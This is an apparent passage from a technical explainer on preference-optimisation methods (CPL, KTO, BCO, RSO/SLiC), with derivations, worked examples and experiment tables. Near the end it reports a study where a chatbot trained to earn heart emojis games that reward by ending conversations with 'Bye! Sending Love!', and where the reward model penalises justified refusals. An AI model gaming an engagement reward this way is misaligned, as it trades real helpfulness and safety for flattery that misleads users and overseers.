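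$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\big(r(s_t,a_t) - \alpha\log\pi(a_t|s_t)\big)\Big]$$

The temperature α sets the size of the bonus. In any one state, the best policy maximises the average of Q\*(s, a) − α log π(a|s). This is the KL-penalised objective from the DPO derivation with Q\* in place of the reward and no reference model, and it has the same kind of solution:

$$\pi^*(a|s) = \frac{\exp\big(Q^*(s,a)/\alpha\big)}{\sum_{a'}\exp\big(Q^*(s,a')/\alpha\big)}$$

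The value V\*(s), which now includes the bonus, is α times the log of the denominator. The formula therefore simplifies to

$$\pi^*(a|s) = \exp\big(A^*(s,a)/\alpha\big), \qquad A^*(s,a) = \alpha\log\pi^*(a|s)$$

For example, if two actions have Q\* values of 1 and 0 and α = 1, then V\* is log(e + 1) ≈ 1.313, and the advantages are −0.313 and −1.313. Their exponentials, 0.731 and 0.269, are the probabilities of the two actions and sum to one.

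The regret model needs only the advantages, and each advantage is now a log-probability. Replacing π\* with the trainable policy and fitting it to the recorded choices gives the CPL loss. With w for the chosen segment and l for the rejected one, it is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CPL}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\alpha\sum_t\gamma^t\log\pi_\theta(a^w_t|s^w_t) \;-\; \alpha\sum_t\gamma^t\log\pi_\theta(a^l_t|s^l_t)\Big)\Big]$$

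The same substitution would not work for partial return. The reward of a step equals its advantage plus the value of the current state, minus the discounted value of the next state. If two segments ended in different states, those values would remain in the loss, and the method would have to estimate them.

The word "contrastive" refers to contrastive learning, in which a network learns to score a positive example above a negative one. (Contrastive preference optimisation, or CPO, is a different method.)

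Hejna and colleagues prove that CPL recovers the optimal policy if it has unlimited preferences that follow the regret model and the policy is flexible enough to fit them. Matching people's choices between segments that differ only in their last action fixes the gap in log-probability between any two actions in the state where the segments diverge. Because the probabilities in a state must sum to one, these gaps determine the probabilities. With less data, the policy is still optimal for some reward function, though not necessarily the one behind the preferences.

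### Why finite data need a regulariser

With a limited dataset, many policies can reach the same minimum loss. Hejna and colleagues give the example of a single state with three actions, where people have compared only the first two and preferred each half the time. A policy with probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 fits these choices perfectly, but so does one with 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, which mostly takes an action that nobody has judged. In robot control this is dangerous, because an unfamiliar action can lead to states that the data do not cover, where the policy's behaviour is arbitrary.

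To prevent this, Hejna and colleagues multiply the rejected segment's sum by a number λ between 0 and 1 (unrelated to ORPO's λ):

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CPL}(\lambda)} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\alpha\sum_t\gamma^t\log\pi_\theta(a^w_t|s^w_t) \;-\; \lambda\,\alpha\sum_t\gamma^t\log\pi_\theta(a^l_t|s^l_t)\Big)\Big]$$

They adapted this regulariser from *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (An, Lee and colleagues, 2023), which also trains a policy directly on preferences. Raising the log-probabilities of both segments by the same amount leaves the original loss unchanged but lowers the regularised one. In the three-action example, the original loss is 0.693 for both policies. With α = 1 and λ = 0.5, the regularised loss is 0.88 for the policy that stays with the compared actions and 1.43 for the other.

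The regulariser makes each update push the chosen segment's probability up 1/λ times as strongly as it pushes the rejected segment's down. The main experiments use λ = 0.5, which makes the upward push twice as strong. ORPO's SFT term also puts more weight on raising the probability of the chosen response.

### DPO as a special case

For a language model that answers a single prompt, the prompt is the state and the whole response is one action that ends the episode. The advantage is then r(x, y) − V\*(x). Both responses start from the same prompt, so V\*(x) cancels and the regret model becomes the ordinary Bradley-Terry model of reward. Treating each token as an action gives the same result when γ = 1, because the token log-probabilities add up to the log-probability of the response.

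*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) states that, in general, the two models coincide when the segments start in the same state and run to the end of the task, and each action has only one possible outcome. Ordinary preference data for language models meet these conditions, so they cannot show whether people judge by regret or by reward.

If the objective has a KL penalty instead of the entropy bonus, the advantage becomes α log(π\*/π_ref), and CPL's loss on single responses is the DPO loss with α as β. The same change applied to longer segments gives a multi-step version of DPO, which Hejna and colleagues call CPL (KL).

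Because CPL has no reference model, its margin on the worked pair is negative, whereas DPO's was 0.5. The log-probabilities are −20 for the chosen response and −12 for the rejected one, so with γ = 1 and α = 0.1 the margin is 0.1 × (−20 + 12) = −0.8 and the loss is 1.171. The pair is wrongly ranked under CPL because the chosen response, which is longer, has the lower total log-probability. The regulariser lowers the margin further, to −1.4 at λ = 0.5. This problem did not arise in the robot experiments because all segments had the same length.

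### Simulated robot tasks

Hejna and colleagues tested CPL on six tasks from MetaWorld, a benchmark in which a simulated robot arm does things such as opening drawers and pressing buttons. For each task they trained a policy, aiming for a success rate of only about 50%, and recorded 2,500 episodes. They cut these into segments of 64 steps and built two kinds of dataset. The dense one had 2,500 segments, with a label for every possible pair (about 3.1 million). The sparse one had 20,000 segments but only 10,000 comparisons. The policies trained on these datasets received either the positions of the arm and the objects (states) or 64 × 64 pixel images.

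CPL had three main competitors:

- SFT, which imitated all the segments and then only the preferred ones
- P-IQL, which fitted a reward model to the preferences and then trained a policy with implicit Q-learning, a reinforcement learning algorithm for fixed datasets
- PPO with a KL penalty, which also collected 3.84 million steps of new experience, and which the researchers ran only on states

The table gives success rates in percent, with a simple average over the six tasks in the last column.

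| Data | Method | Bin Picking | Button Press | Door Open | Drawer Open | Plate Slide | Sweep Into | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| States, dense | SFT | 66.9 | 21.6 | 63.3 | 62.6 | 41.6 | 51.9 | 51.3 |
| | P-IQL | 70.6 | 16.2 | 69.0 | 71.1 | 49.6 | 60.6 | 56.2 |
| | PPO | 83.7 | 22.7 | 79.3 | 66.7 | 51.5 | 55.3 | 59.9 |
| | CPL | 80.0 | 24.5 | 80.0 | 83.6 | 61.1 | 70.4 | 66.6 |
| States, sparse | SFT | 67.0 | 21.4 | 63.6 | 63.5 | 41.9 | 50.9 | 51.4 |
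| | P-IQL | 75.0 | 19.5 | 79.0 | 76.2 | 55.5 | 73.4 | 63.1 |
| | PPO | 68.0 | 24.5 | 82.8 | 63.2 | 60.7 | 58.2 | 59.6 |
| | CPL | 83.2 | 29.8 | 77.9 | 79.1 | 56.4 | 81.2 | 67.9 |
| Images, dense | SFT | 74.7 | 20.8 | 62.9 | 64.5 | 44.5 | 52.5 | 53.3 |
| | P-IQL | 83.7 | 22.1 | 68.0 | 76.0 | 51.2 | 67.7 | 61.5 |
| | CPL | 80.0 | 27.5 | 73.6 | 80.3 | 57.3 | 68.3 | 64.5 |
| Images, sparse | SFT | 71.5 | 22.3 | 65.2 | 67.5 | 41.3 | 55.8 | 53.9 |
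| | P-IQL | 80.0 | 27.2 | 74.8 | 80.3 | 54.8 | 72.5 | 64.9 |
| | CPL | 78.5 | 31.3 | 70.2 | 79.5 | 61.0 | 72.0 | 65.4 |

CPL leads P-IQL by an average of 10 points with states and dense comparisons, but the lead nearly disappears with images and sparse comparisons, where P-IQL is ahead on four of the six tasks. Hejna and colleagues suggest that randomly shifting the images, a standard form of data augmentation, helped P-IQL estimate values. They also found PPO very sensitive to its KL coefficient, so a better-tuned PPO might have scored higher. Imitating only the top 5% or 10% of episodes by true reward gave an average success rate of less than 50%, so CPL did more than copy the best behaviour in the data.

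CPL also trained faster than P-IQL, taking 10.2 hours instead of 16.5 for 200,000 steps of training from images on one graphics card. CPL's policy had 2.1 million parameters, while P-IQL's reward model, two value networks and policy had 9.6 million in total.

Hejna and colleagues labelled these segments with an oracle instead of human judgments. They trained a separate agent that solved each task every time, then used its value estimates to prefer the segment with lower regret. The labels therefore follow the model that CPL assumes, whereas P-IQL fits its reward model as if they reflected partial return. Hejna and colleagues argue that this should help P-IQL if anything, because it ends up using the optimal advantage as its reward. The exact optimal advantage has the same best policy as the true reward and measures how good each action was after every step, but a learned approximation is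 not guaranteed to do either. The experiments show that CPL works well when its assumption holds, but they don't test whether human preferences satisfy it.

Even with the oracle, several ways of computing regret that should have been equivalent in theory gave different labels in practice. The researchers chose the one that agreed best with the others.

### Human preferences

Hejna and colleagues also used human preferences on D4RL, a benchmark of recorded behaviour from simulated walking and hopping robots. Each dataset had only 100 or 500 comparisons. In the scores below, 100 is roughly expert performance. Preference Transformer learns a reward model with a transformer, then trains a policy as P-IQL does.

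| Dataset | P-IQL | Preference Transformer | CPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper-Medium-Expert | 88.6 | 86.7 | 109.1 |
| Walker-Medium-Expert | 99.9 | 110.2 | 109.2 |
| Hopper-Medium-Replay | 60.2 | 78.9 | 72.4 |
| Walker-Medium-Replay | 71.6 | 76.6 | 48.3 |

CPL was clearly best on one dataset and clearly worst on another, Walker-Medium-Replay. Hejna and colleagues suspect that the Walker-Medium-Replay labels fit the regret model badly because one person produced them by following rules planned in advance.

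With so few comparisons, CPL also needed more labelled pairs. Following An and colleagues, the researchers first trained a network to predict which of two segments the person would prefer, then used it to label many more pairs. They point out that this predictor is not a reward function, since it takes whole segments rather than single steps. But it is still a separate network trained on preferences to rank behaviour, which CPL otherwise doesn't use.

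Knox and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on how people judge. They recruited participants online and taught them a game in which a delivery van crosses a 10 × 10 grid, collecting coins and avoiding roadblocks and sheep. Participants then compared pairs of short routes. Excluding people who had misunderstood the game left 1,812 preferences from 50 participants. On choices held out from fitting, the average loss was 0.62 for partial return and 0.57 for regret, against 0.69 for guessing. These losses mean the models gave the participants' actual choices a typical probability of 54% and 57%, so regret predicted better, but neither model predicted well.

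The difference mattered more when the researchers learned reward functions from the preferences. The regret model led to near-optimal policies more often than the partial return model with about 20 to 90 preferences, and both always did with about 180 or more. The partial return model did this well only with an additional round of comparisons chosen to help it. Without that round, its policies were worse than acting at random.

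This was one small game with no element of chance, and the participants had learned its rewards in advance as sums of money. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, point out that without chance, low regret cannot be separated from a large improvement in prospects between the start and end of a segment. The two differ when a good decision has an unlucky result. A person who judges by results would then prefer a lucky mistake to the good decision, whereas the regret model predicts the opposite.

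Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also show that the way people judge segments can be changed. They kept the rewards the same and tried to move participants towards one of two preference models, partial return or regret. Showing participants the relevant quantity for each segment worked for both models, and so did training them to use it. Rewording the question had significant effects only for some models and settings. When participants had to apply their training in a new game, the training no longer worked for one of the two models, possibly because the task was too tiring. Whether CPL's assumption is true therefore depends partly on how developers collect the preferences, and they could choose instructions that make it more accurate.

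### Later versions

CPL's regret compares an action with the best alternative and assumes that behaviour after the action is also the best possible. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, drop the second part. Their method, RePO, learns from preferences between partly finished chains of reasoning, where regret and reward do not coincide because the answer is still to come. They argue that a person who judges an unfinished chain imagines how it will probably continue, which may not be optimal. For a reasoning step o after context c, their score is

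$$-\mathrm{regret} = \alpha\left[\log\frac{\pi^*(o|c)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(o|c)} - D\right]$$

D measures how far the policy that continues the chain diverges from the optimal one. If the continuation is optimal, D is zero and the score is the same as in CPL (KL). Kim and colleagues report consistent gains on mathematical reasoning benchmarks and human preference datasets.

*Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (Gong, Varakantham and Kumar, 2026) also builds on CPL (KL) with PRESA, a method for robot control. PRESA's data consists of pairs of segments, with a preference between the two segments and a safe or unsafe label for each. A second loss, modelled on KTO, raises the policy's score for safe segments and lowers it for unsafe ones. PRESA treats this loss as a constraint on the preference loss, so that the policy cannot trade safety for reward. On tasks with synthetic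 and human feedback, Gong and colleagues found that PRESA outperformed earlier methods, including some with access to the true rewards and safety costs.

Hejna and colleagues proposed multi-turn conversations as a natural use of CPL in language models, but knew of no dataset with multi-turn preferences. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, training pipelines have still not widely adopted multi-turn interactions. The regret assumption would matter more for conversations than for single responses. The user's replies are partly unpredictable, so a conversation can go badly after a good answer, and annotators would have to judge the model's decisions rather than the outcome. Training on long conversations would also take a lot of memory, because CPL computes its loss over whole segments.

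## How does KTO learn from separate good and bad labels?

DPO, ORPO and CPL learn from comparisons, but chatbot users usually see only one response, which they may rate with a thumbs up or thumbs down. KTO can learn from these ratings. Each training example is a prompt, one response and a label of good or bad, and the dataset does not need to contain another response to the same prompt.

A comparison shows which of two responses is better, but not whether either is good. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down label rates one response by itself, so it can't be used to rank two responses that both got a thumbs-up. Ethayarajh and colleagues built a loss for such labels from prospect theory, an account of human choice by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky.

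### From gambles to loss functions

Prospect theory describes how people value uncertain outcomes such as gambles. People judge an outcome by how far it lies above or below a reference point, for example the money they already have. They give a loss more weight than a gain of the same size (loss aversion), and each extra dollar matters less to them the further the outcome already is from the reference point (diminishing sensitivity). Tversky and Kahneman put all of this into one value function, for an outcome z and a reference point z₀:

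$$v(z)=\begin{cases}(z-z_0)^{a} & \text{if } z\ge z_0\\ -\kappa\,(z_0-z)^{a} & \text{if } z<z_0\end{cases}$$

In their 1992 experiments, the median participant had a = 0.88 and κ = 2.25. A $100 gain is then worth 57.5 and a $100 loss is worth −129.5, so a typical person would refuse to bet $100 on a coin toss. A $200 gain is worth 105.9, which is less than twice the value of a $100 gain.

The theory also has a weighting function, because people overestimate the chance of rare events. Ethayarajh and colleagues leave it out on the grounds that people never see the full distribution of a model's responses. They keep the value function and put the implied reward in the place of money. A loss is "human-aware", in their terms, if it has the form

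$$\mathbb{E}\Big[c_{x,y}\;v_{x,y}\big(r_\theta(x,y)-\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim Q}[r_\theta(x,y')]\big)\Big]+C$$

Here r_θ is the implied reward times a scaling factor, such as DPO's β. The value function v must never decrease as its input rises. Q is a distribution over responses, and the average reward under Q is the reference point. Q may depend on the policy and the reference model, but the scaling factor, v, c and C must not.

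DPO fits this form. Its reference point is the reward of the rejected response, and its value function is the log of the sigmoid. PPO's clipped objective also fits, for a single update on a fixed batch, if the policy that generated the batch is treated as the reference model. The probability ratio ρ is then the exponential of the implied reward, and clipping only flattens this curve in places, so the value never decreases as the implied reward rises. The reference point has to be zero, so the proof in the 2026 revision of the paper defines Q as a mixture of the old and new policies with an average implied reward of zero.

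SLiC, an earlier method that enforces a margin between raw log-probabilities, is not a human-aware loss. When the policy and the reference model are identical, every implied reward is zero, so a human-aware loss must have the same value for every such model. DPO's loss is always log 2 in this case, but SLiC's still varies from model to model. ORPO's loss also varies, so it is not a human-aware loss either.

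The definition of a human-aware loss requires a reference point but not loss aversion or diminishing sensitivity, so a loss can qualify without closely resembling human judgement. Ethayarajh and colleagues tested whether qualifying matters by comparing two human-aware methods, DPO and an offline variant of PPO, with two that don't qualify, SLiC and conditional SFT, which marks good and bad responses with different control tokens. The human-aware methods did at least as well at every model size, but the gap was statistically significant only for models with at least 13 billion parameters. Two methods of each kind are too few to show that meeting the definition caused the gap.

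The offline PPO variant in that experiment used a reward of +1 for every chosen response and −1 for every rejected one instead of a learned reward, yet it matched DPO on every model except the largest, Llama 30B. This result led to KTO because it suggested that good and bad labels might be enough.

### The KTO loss

The exponent in Tversky and Kahneman's function makes training numerically unstable, so KTO uses the logistic function, which also flattens out in both directions. The losses for a good and a bad response are

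$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{good}}=\lambda_D\big[1-\sigma\big(\beta\,(h_\theta(y)-z_0)\big)\big],\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{bad}}=\lambda_U\big[1-\sigma\big(\beta\,(z_0-h_\theta(y))\big)\big]$$

where $h_\theta$ is the implied reward, and λ_D and λ_U are weights for desirable and undesirable examples, both 1 by default. The reference point z₀ is the KL divergence of the policy from the reference model, which is the average implied reward of the policy's own responses. KTO thus treats a response as a gain if its implied reward exceeds that of a typical response.

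In the worked pair, the implied reward is 4 for the good response and −1 for the bad one. With β = 0.1 and z₀ = 1, the good response has a loss of 1 − σ(0.3) = 0.426 and the bad one a loss of 1 − σ(0.2) = 0.450. Neither loss depends on the other response, so the two responses could have come from different prompts.

Gradients do not flow through z₀, which only sets how far each loss has flattened. According to Ethayarajh and colleagues, if the policy raises the probability of a good response in a blunt way that also moves the policy away from the reference model in general, z₀ rises too and the loss does not improve. The policy therefore has to learn what makes the response good.

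Computing z₀ exactly would mean sampling from the policy throughout training, a slow step that direct alignment methods avoid. KTO instead pairs each prompt in a small batch with the response to the next prompt, averages the implied rewards of these mismatched pairs and replaces a negative average with zero. If four mismatched pairs have implied rewards of 3, −1, 2 and 0, the estimate is 1. The correctly matched responses would give a poor estimate because people have often picked them as clear examples of good or bad answers, which have extreme rewards.

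The researchers acknowledge that the estimate is biased. It tends to approach zero when the good examples have already been used for SFT, so developers can then set z₀ = 0 and skip the extra computation. *Safe at the Margins* (2025), a study of safety training for Singlish, found that rewards and gradients were unstable under KTO. The paper suggests that z₀ flattens the loss in the wrong places and proposes a sign correction.

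When good and bad examples are unequal in number, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend choosing the weights so that

$$1\;\le\;\frac{\lambda_D\,n_D}{\lambda_U\,n_U}\;\le\;\frac{3}{2}$$

where n_D and n_U are the numbers of good and bad examples. With one good example for every ten bad ones, λ_U = 1 and λ_D lies between 10 and 15. They found this range by experiment and expect that tasks such as preventing toxic output may need more weight on the bad examples. KTO also needs a learning rate 2 to 10 times as high as DPO's. At the start of training, its push on each response is at most half of DPO's for the same β.

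### The original experiments

Ethayarajh and colleagues made most of their data by splitting preference pairs and labeling each chosen response good and each rejected one bad, an assumption they call naive. They first trained Pythia models with 1.4 to 12 billion parameters and original Llama models with 7 to 30 billion. They used GPT-4 to compare the trained models' outputs with the responses that would have served as SFT targets.

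After SFT, KTO and DPO performed about equally well at all model sizes. Without SFT, KTO beat DPO on the three Llama models, and the difference was significant at 7 and 30 billion parameters. There was no difference on the Pythia models. DPO without SFT produced much longer answers and sometimes invented whole conversations. Llama 13B and 30B did about as well with KTO alone as with SFT followed by KTO.

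The most quoted result comes from training the SFT version of Zephyr for one epoch on UltraFeedback. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and BIG-Bench Hard (BBH, difficult reasoning tasks). KTO uses β = 0.1 and equal weights except where noted.

| Training after SFT | GSM8K | BBH |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.0 | 46.3 |
| DPO | 40.0 | 44.1 |
| ORPO | 36.5 | 47.5 |
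| KTO | 53.5 | 52.6 |
| KTO, one response per prompt | 50.0 | 49.9 |
| KTO, z₀ removed | 49.5 | 49.0 |
| KTO, −log σ in place of 1 − σ | 42.5 | 43.2 |
| KTO, straight-line value function | 42.0 | 6.1 |
| KTO, good examples at half weight | 47.0 | 30.5 |
| KTO, good examples at double weight | 43.0 | 45.3 |

KTO's largest lead over DPO on the six benchmarks was 13.5 points, on GSM8K. It led by less than one point on general knowledge and on programming, and trailed by 5.3 points on TydiQA, which tests question answering. The GSM8K scores are all multiples of half a point, which would fit a sample of 200 questions. With that sample size, each score would have a standard error of about 3.5 points. Chance could explain the 4-point drop from removing the reference point z₀, but would not easily explain the lead over DPO. The flattening of the loss seems to matter more than the reference point,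 because both replacements for the logistic shape lowered the GSM8K score by at least 11 points.

KTO might have benefited from data that began as pairs. To check, Ethayarajh and colleagues kept only one response per prompt. This halved the UltraFeedback data, but KTO still scored 10 points higher than DPO on GSM8K. With Llama 7B, they randomly discarded up to 90% of the good examples and raised λ_D to 13.33, and KTO still outperformed DPO. With Mistral 7B on the OpenAssistant dataset, KTO with one response per prompt used 72% less data than full KTO. It beat the SFT targets in 63.1% of comparisons, compared with 60.0% for DPO, though the 90% confidence intervals of about 3.6 points overlap. Human judges saw a clearer difference between the full versions, with win rates of 72.9% for KTO and 62.1% for DPO over 214 comparisons each.

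All these tests removed responses at random, so the good and bad examples still came from the same kinds of prompt. In feedback from real users, they may come from different kinds.

### Noisy labels and hard examples

KTO's gradient is strongest when a response's implied reward equals z₀ and weakens as the reward moves away from z₀ in either direction. With β = 0.1, a response labelled good whose implied reward is 50 below z₀ gets under 3% of the maximum weight. DPO instead gives the most weight to the pairs it ranks most wrongly.

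If the label is wrong, ignoring the example is an advantage. Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, analyse losses for which ℓ(z) + ℓ(−z) is a constant K. The loss 1 − σ(z) is one of them, with K = 1. If a fraction ε of the labels is flipped at random, the expected loss becomes

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(z)+\varepsilon\,\ell(-z)=(1-2\varepsilon)\,\ell(z)+\varepsilon K$$

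With 10% of labels wrong, the expected loss is 0.8 times the clean loss plus 0.1, so the same policy minimises both. DPO's −log σ(z) lacks this property. Nishimori and colleagues prove their result for pairwise losses, but the same algebra applies to KTO when the weights are equal and z₀ is fixed. Their proof also covers errors that are more common in one direction, because swapping the two responses in a pair flips the label. That part doesn't extend to KTO, because single labels have no such symmetry. Users ignore good suggestions far more often than they click bad ones, so errors in single labels can be uneven in this way.

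Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that the same fading gradient may make KTO ignore correctly labelled examples that are hard to learn but necessary, and so underfit complex data. They suggest a lower β and more epochs. At β = 0.01, the response in the example above would get 94% of the maximum weight, but KTO would also down-weight mislabelled examples much less. They expect DPO to work better than KTO on preference pairs with little noise and few contradictions.

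### Raters who contradict each other

Ethayarajh and colleagues also argue that KTO handles disagreement between raters better than DPO. Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, a and b, and a majority p of raters prefers a. DPO's loss is lowest when the policy's implied probability of preferring a equals p, which gives

$$\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi(b)}=\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(b)}$$

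With a 60:40 split, the first factor is 1.5 at β = 1. If the reference model makes b, the minority's choice, more than 1.5 times as likely as the majority's choice, b is still the more likely response under the best DPO policy. At β = 0.1, the factor is 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, so the reference model would have to make b more than 58 times as likely for this to happen.

This is correct, but it applies equally to RLHF, which has the same optimum as DPO when its reward model is fitted to the same votes. The objection is therefore to the KL-penalised objective, which treats a narrow majority as weak evidence for moving the policy away from the reference model.

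Under the revised theorem, a KTO update is guaranteed only to raise the probability of the majority's response relative to the minority's, provided that λ_D = λ_U and z₀ stays fixed during the update. DPO's first updates do this as well. With continued training, DPO would settle at the ratio above, whereas KTO's loss would keep falling until b had no probability left. A 51:49 split would lead to the same end as a 99:1 split, only more slowly. This is useful if the minority made mistakes, but if people's tastes really differ, it erases that difference. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that siding with the majority conflicts with many theories of fairness and could make users' preferences more alike.

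The weights are also usually unequal when the data are unbalanced. With λ_D = 13.33 and λ_U = 1, as in the Llama 7B experiment, KTO raises the probability of any response that more than 7% of its raters mark as good, even if most mark it as bad. That may be sensible where raters seldom mark anything as good.

### Does prospect theory explain the results?

Prospect theory inspired KTO's loss, but there is only weak evidence that the theory explains the method's success. With its default weights, KTO has no loss aversion, because the logistic function is equally steep on both sides of the reference point. Halving the weight of good examples makes bad ones count twice as much as good ones, close to the ratio of 2.25 for human loss aversion, but this change cut the BBH score from 52.6 to 30.5. The recommended weights slightly favour gains instead.

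KTO treats the log-ratio of a response's probabilities under two models as the outcome, but a rater who presses thumbs-down has read only the response. Ethayarajh and colleagues write that a value function for monetary gambles almost certainly differs from how people judge text. To explain why KTO can beat DPO, they offer a theorem that, with a fixed reference point, two reward functions can predict the same preferences but assign different human values to the responses. The theorem also shows that the two functions have the same best policy, so it gives little reason to expect better answers from KTO.

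Simpler explanations exist. Symmetric losses account for the tolerance of random label errors without any psychology. Jung, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, explain why separate labels can replace pairs at all. They treat the implied reward, scaled by β, as the output of a classifier that labels responses good or bad, and show that its ordinary loss is always larger than DPO's:

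$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta[h_w-h_l]\big)\;<\;-\log\sigma(\beta h_w)\;-\;\log\sigma(-\beta h_l)$$

For the worked pair, the DPO loss is 0.474 and its upper bound is 1.157. Lowering the bound limits how large the DPO loss can be, and the bound needs no pairs because it is a sum of separate terms. Binary classifier optimisation (BCO) also subtracts a reference point halfway between the average rewards of good and bad examples, which makes the bound tighter.

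On paired data, Jung and colleagues found that BCO performed about as well as DPO and KTO. Yet BCO uses −log σ, the shape that lowered KTO's GSM8K score by 11 points in the ablation. The results don't strictly conflict, because the reference points, models and benchmarks differ, but they make it hard to argue that the human-like shape is essential.

In *Humanline*, Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025) extend the theory by adding the distorted perception of probability that KTO leaves out. Their variants of DPO, KTO and GRPO clip each token's probability ratio and regularly replace the reference model with a recent copy of the policy. Models trained with these variants on good offline data followed instructions as well as models trained online. However, most of the gain came from updating the reference model, and the GRPO variant also helped on mathematics problems, where the correct answer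 doesn't depend on human perception. The researchers concede that prospect theory may not extend to generated text.

### Feedback that never came in pairs

In real feedback, unlike in split pairs, the good and bad labels tend to come from different prompts. Jung and colleagues point out that a model that writes well but codes badly will get thumbs-up on writing and thumbs-down on code. BCO corrects for this by giving more weight to bad examples whose prompts resemble those of the good ones.

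They simulated the problem with UltraFeedback by counting only responses with the top helpfulness score as good. KTO failed to improve StableLM, a model with 1.6 billion parameters, on two of three such datasets, while BCO improved it on all three. KTO worked better on Mistral 7B. All methods used the same learning rate, which may have put KTO at a disadvantage. The result still qualifies the finding that KTO can do without 90% of its good examples.

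*MR-ALIGN* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used labels that could not form pairs. Qwen3-8B answered factual questions with and without a reasoning stage. A chain of reasoning counted as good if the model was right only with it, and as bad if the model was right only without it, so no question had both. This gave 4,830 good and 2,143 bad examples. Plain KTO raised accuracy on the NQ-Open question set from 34.1% to 35.5% for Qwen3-8B but lowered it from 29.9% to 29.2% for Qwen3-4B. For a distilled DeepSeek model, KTO raised accuracy from 2.9% to 8.5%, while SFT raised it to 10.9%. The bad examples evidently added little here. A version of KTO that gave more weight to distinctive reasoning steps did better on all three models.

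Programs can supply single labels too. *Step-KTO* (2025) marks each step and the final answer of a mathematical solution as right or wrong, and *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (2026) extends KTO to labels obtained by running code.

The largest KTO deployment with published results is Xiaobu, an assistant on OPPO phones with more than 150 million monthly users. *InitGen* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the model that suggests queries when a user opens the assistant. The model writes a whole set of suggestions at once, and other software decides which to display. A click on one suggestion does not rank the rest, and a suggestion that nobody saw has no label. The researchers therefore label the whole set as good if the user clicked any displayed suggestion and bad otherwise, and train the model on these labels with a weighted KTO loss.

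In a live test, the system raised the click-through rate from 0.95% to 1.61%. The baseline already used standard KTO, so the test measures the effect of the additions, including the weights and regular retraining on recent data, and does not compare KTO with another loss.

How to weight clicks remains unsettled even within this one product. In *ToolRec*, which covers Xiaobu's suggestions for follow-up queries, Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026) reason that a user who rarely clicks reveals little by not clicking. They therefore reduce the weight of that user's bad labels and raise the weight of the good ones. Shi and colleagues instead raise the weight of all labels, good and bad, from groups with low click rates. Both systems improved click-through rates in live tests.

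Methods other than KTO can also learn from unpaired feedback. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model at Meta to predict which chatbot messages would receive a heart emoji. Only about 0.1% of messages did, so they raised the share of positive examples to 10% of the training data. They then trained a Llama model with 70 billion parameters against this reward model and two others, for helpfulness and safety. The version trained with the heaviest weight on hearts received 28% more of them in a live test, but its helpfulness and safety scores fell. When Han and colleagues optimised too strongly for hearts, the model learned to end conversations with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!" The reward model also sometimes penalised justified refusals, because users seldom give refusals hearts. A KTO policy trained on the same labels would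 be subject to the same bias, without a separate safety reward to offset it.

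## How does rejection sampling choose the responses to compare?

Developers usually apply DPO, ORPO and KTO to whatever responses a dataset contains. Other models often wrote those responses, so the policy learns to rank text that it would rarely produce. RSO mainly changes the data, using a reward model to select and label new responses, and keeps a loss close to DPO's.

### Two meanings of the term

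In work on language models, "rejection sampling" often means best-of-N, which generates N responses to a prompt, scores them with a reward model and discards all but the best one or few. RAFT (reward-ranked fine-tuning) then fine-tunes the model on the best response to each prompt, while ReST (reinforced self-training) fine-tunes it on every response that scores above a threshold. Winata and colleagues class both as SFT-like methods, and neither trains on the discarded responses.

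Some authors use "rejection sampling" even more loosely. *Q-Reflector* (2026), which trains a model to judge actions in a graphical interface, describes a stage called "rejection-sampled DPO". The model answers each example five times, and the researchers pair correct answers with incorrect ones. This stage needs no reward model because the researchers already know the right verdict.

RSO uses rejection sampling in the statistical sense, as a way to sample from a distribution that is hard to sample directly. The procedure takes draws from an easier distribution and keeps each with a probability chosen so that the kept draws follow the harder one. A mediocre draw can be kept, but less often than a good one.

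### SLiC and the hinge loss

RSO builds on sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC), which Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *SLiC-HF*, adapted to human preferences. Its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SLiC}} = \max\big(0,\; \delta - \log\pi_\theta(y_w|x) + \log\pi_\theta(y_l|x)\big) - \lambda\log\pi_\theta(y_{\mathrm{ref}}|x)$$

The first term is a hinge loss. It decreases linearly as the chosen response's log-probability rises relative to the rejected one's, and is zero once the chosen response leads by at least the margin δ. The second term is an SFT loss on a good response, y_ref, which keeps the policy near the SFT model without holding a copy of that model in memory. Both δ and λ have different meanings here than in ORPO. With δ = 1, the worked pair has a hinge loss of 1 + 20 − 12 = 9, because SLiC compares raw log-probabilities and the chosen response is longer.

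Liu and colleagues describe DPO as logistic regression. It fits a classifier that predicts which response people prefer, and the classifier's input is the gap in implied reward multiplied by a slope η. DPO sets η equal to β, but RSO treats it as a separate parameter. Replacing the logistic loss with a hinge loss gives a support vector machine, a classifier that ignores examples already on the right side by a wide enough margin:

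$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{hinge}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\max\big(0,\; 1 - \eta\,[\,h_\theta(y_w) - h_\theta(y_l)\,]\big)\Big]$$

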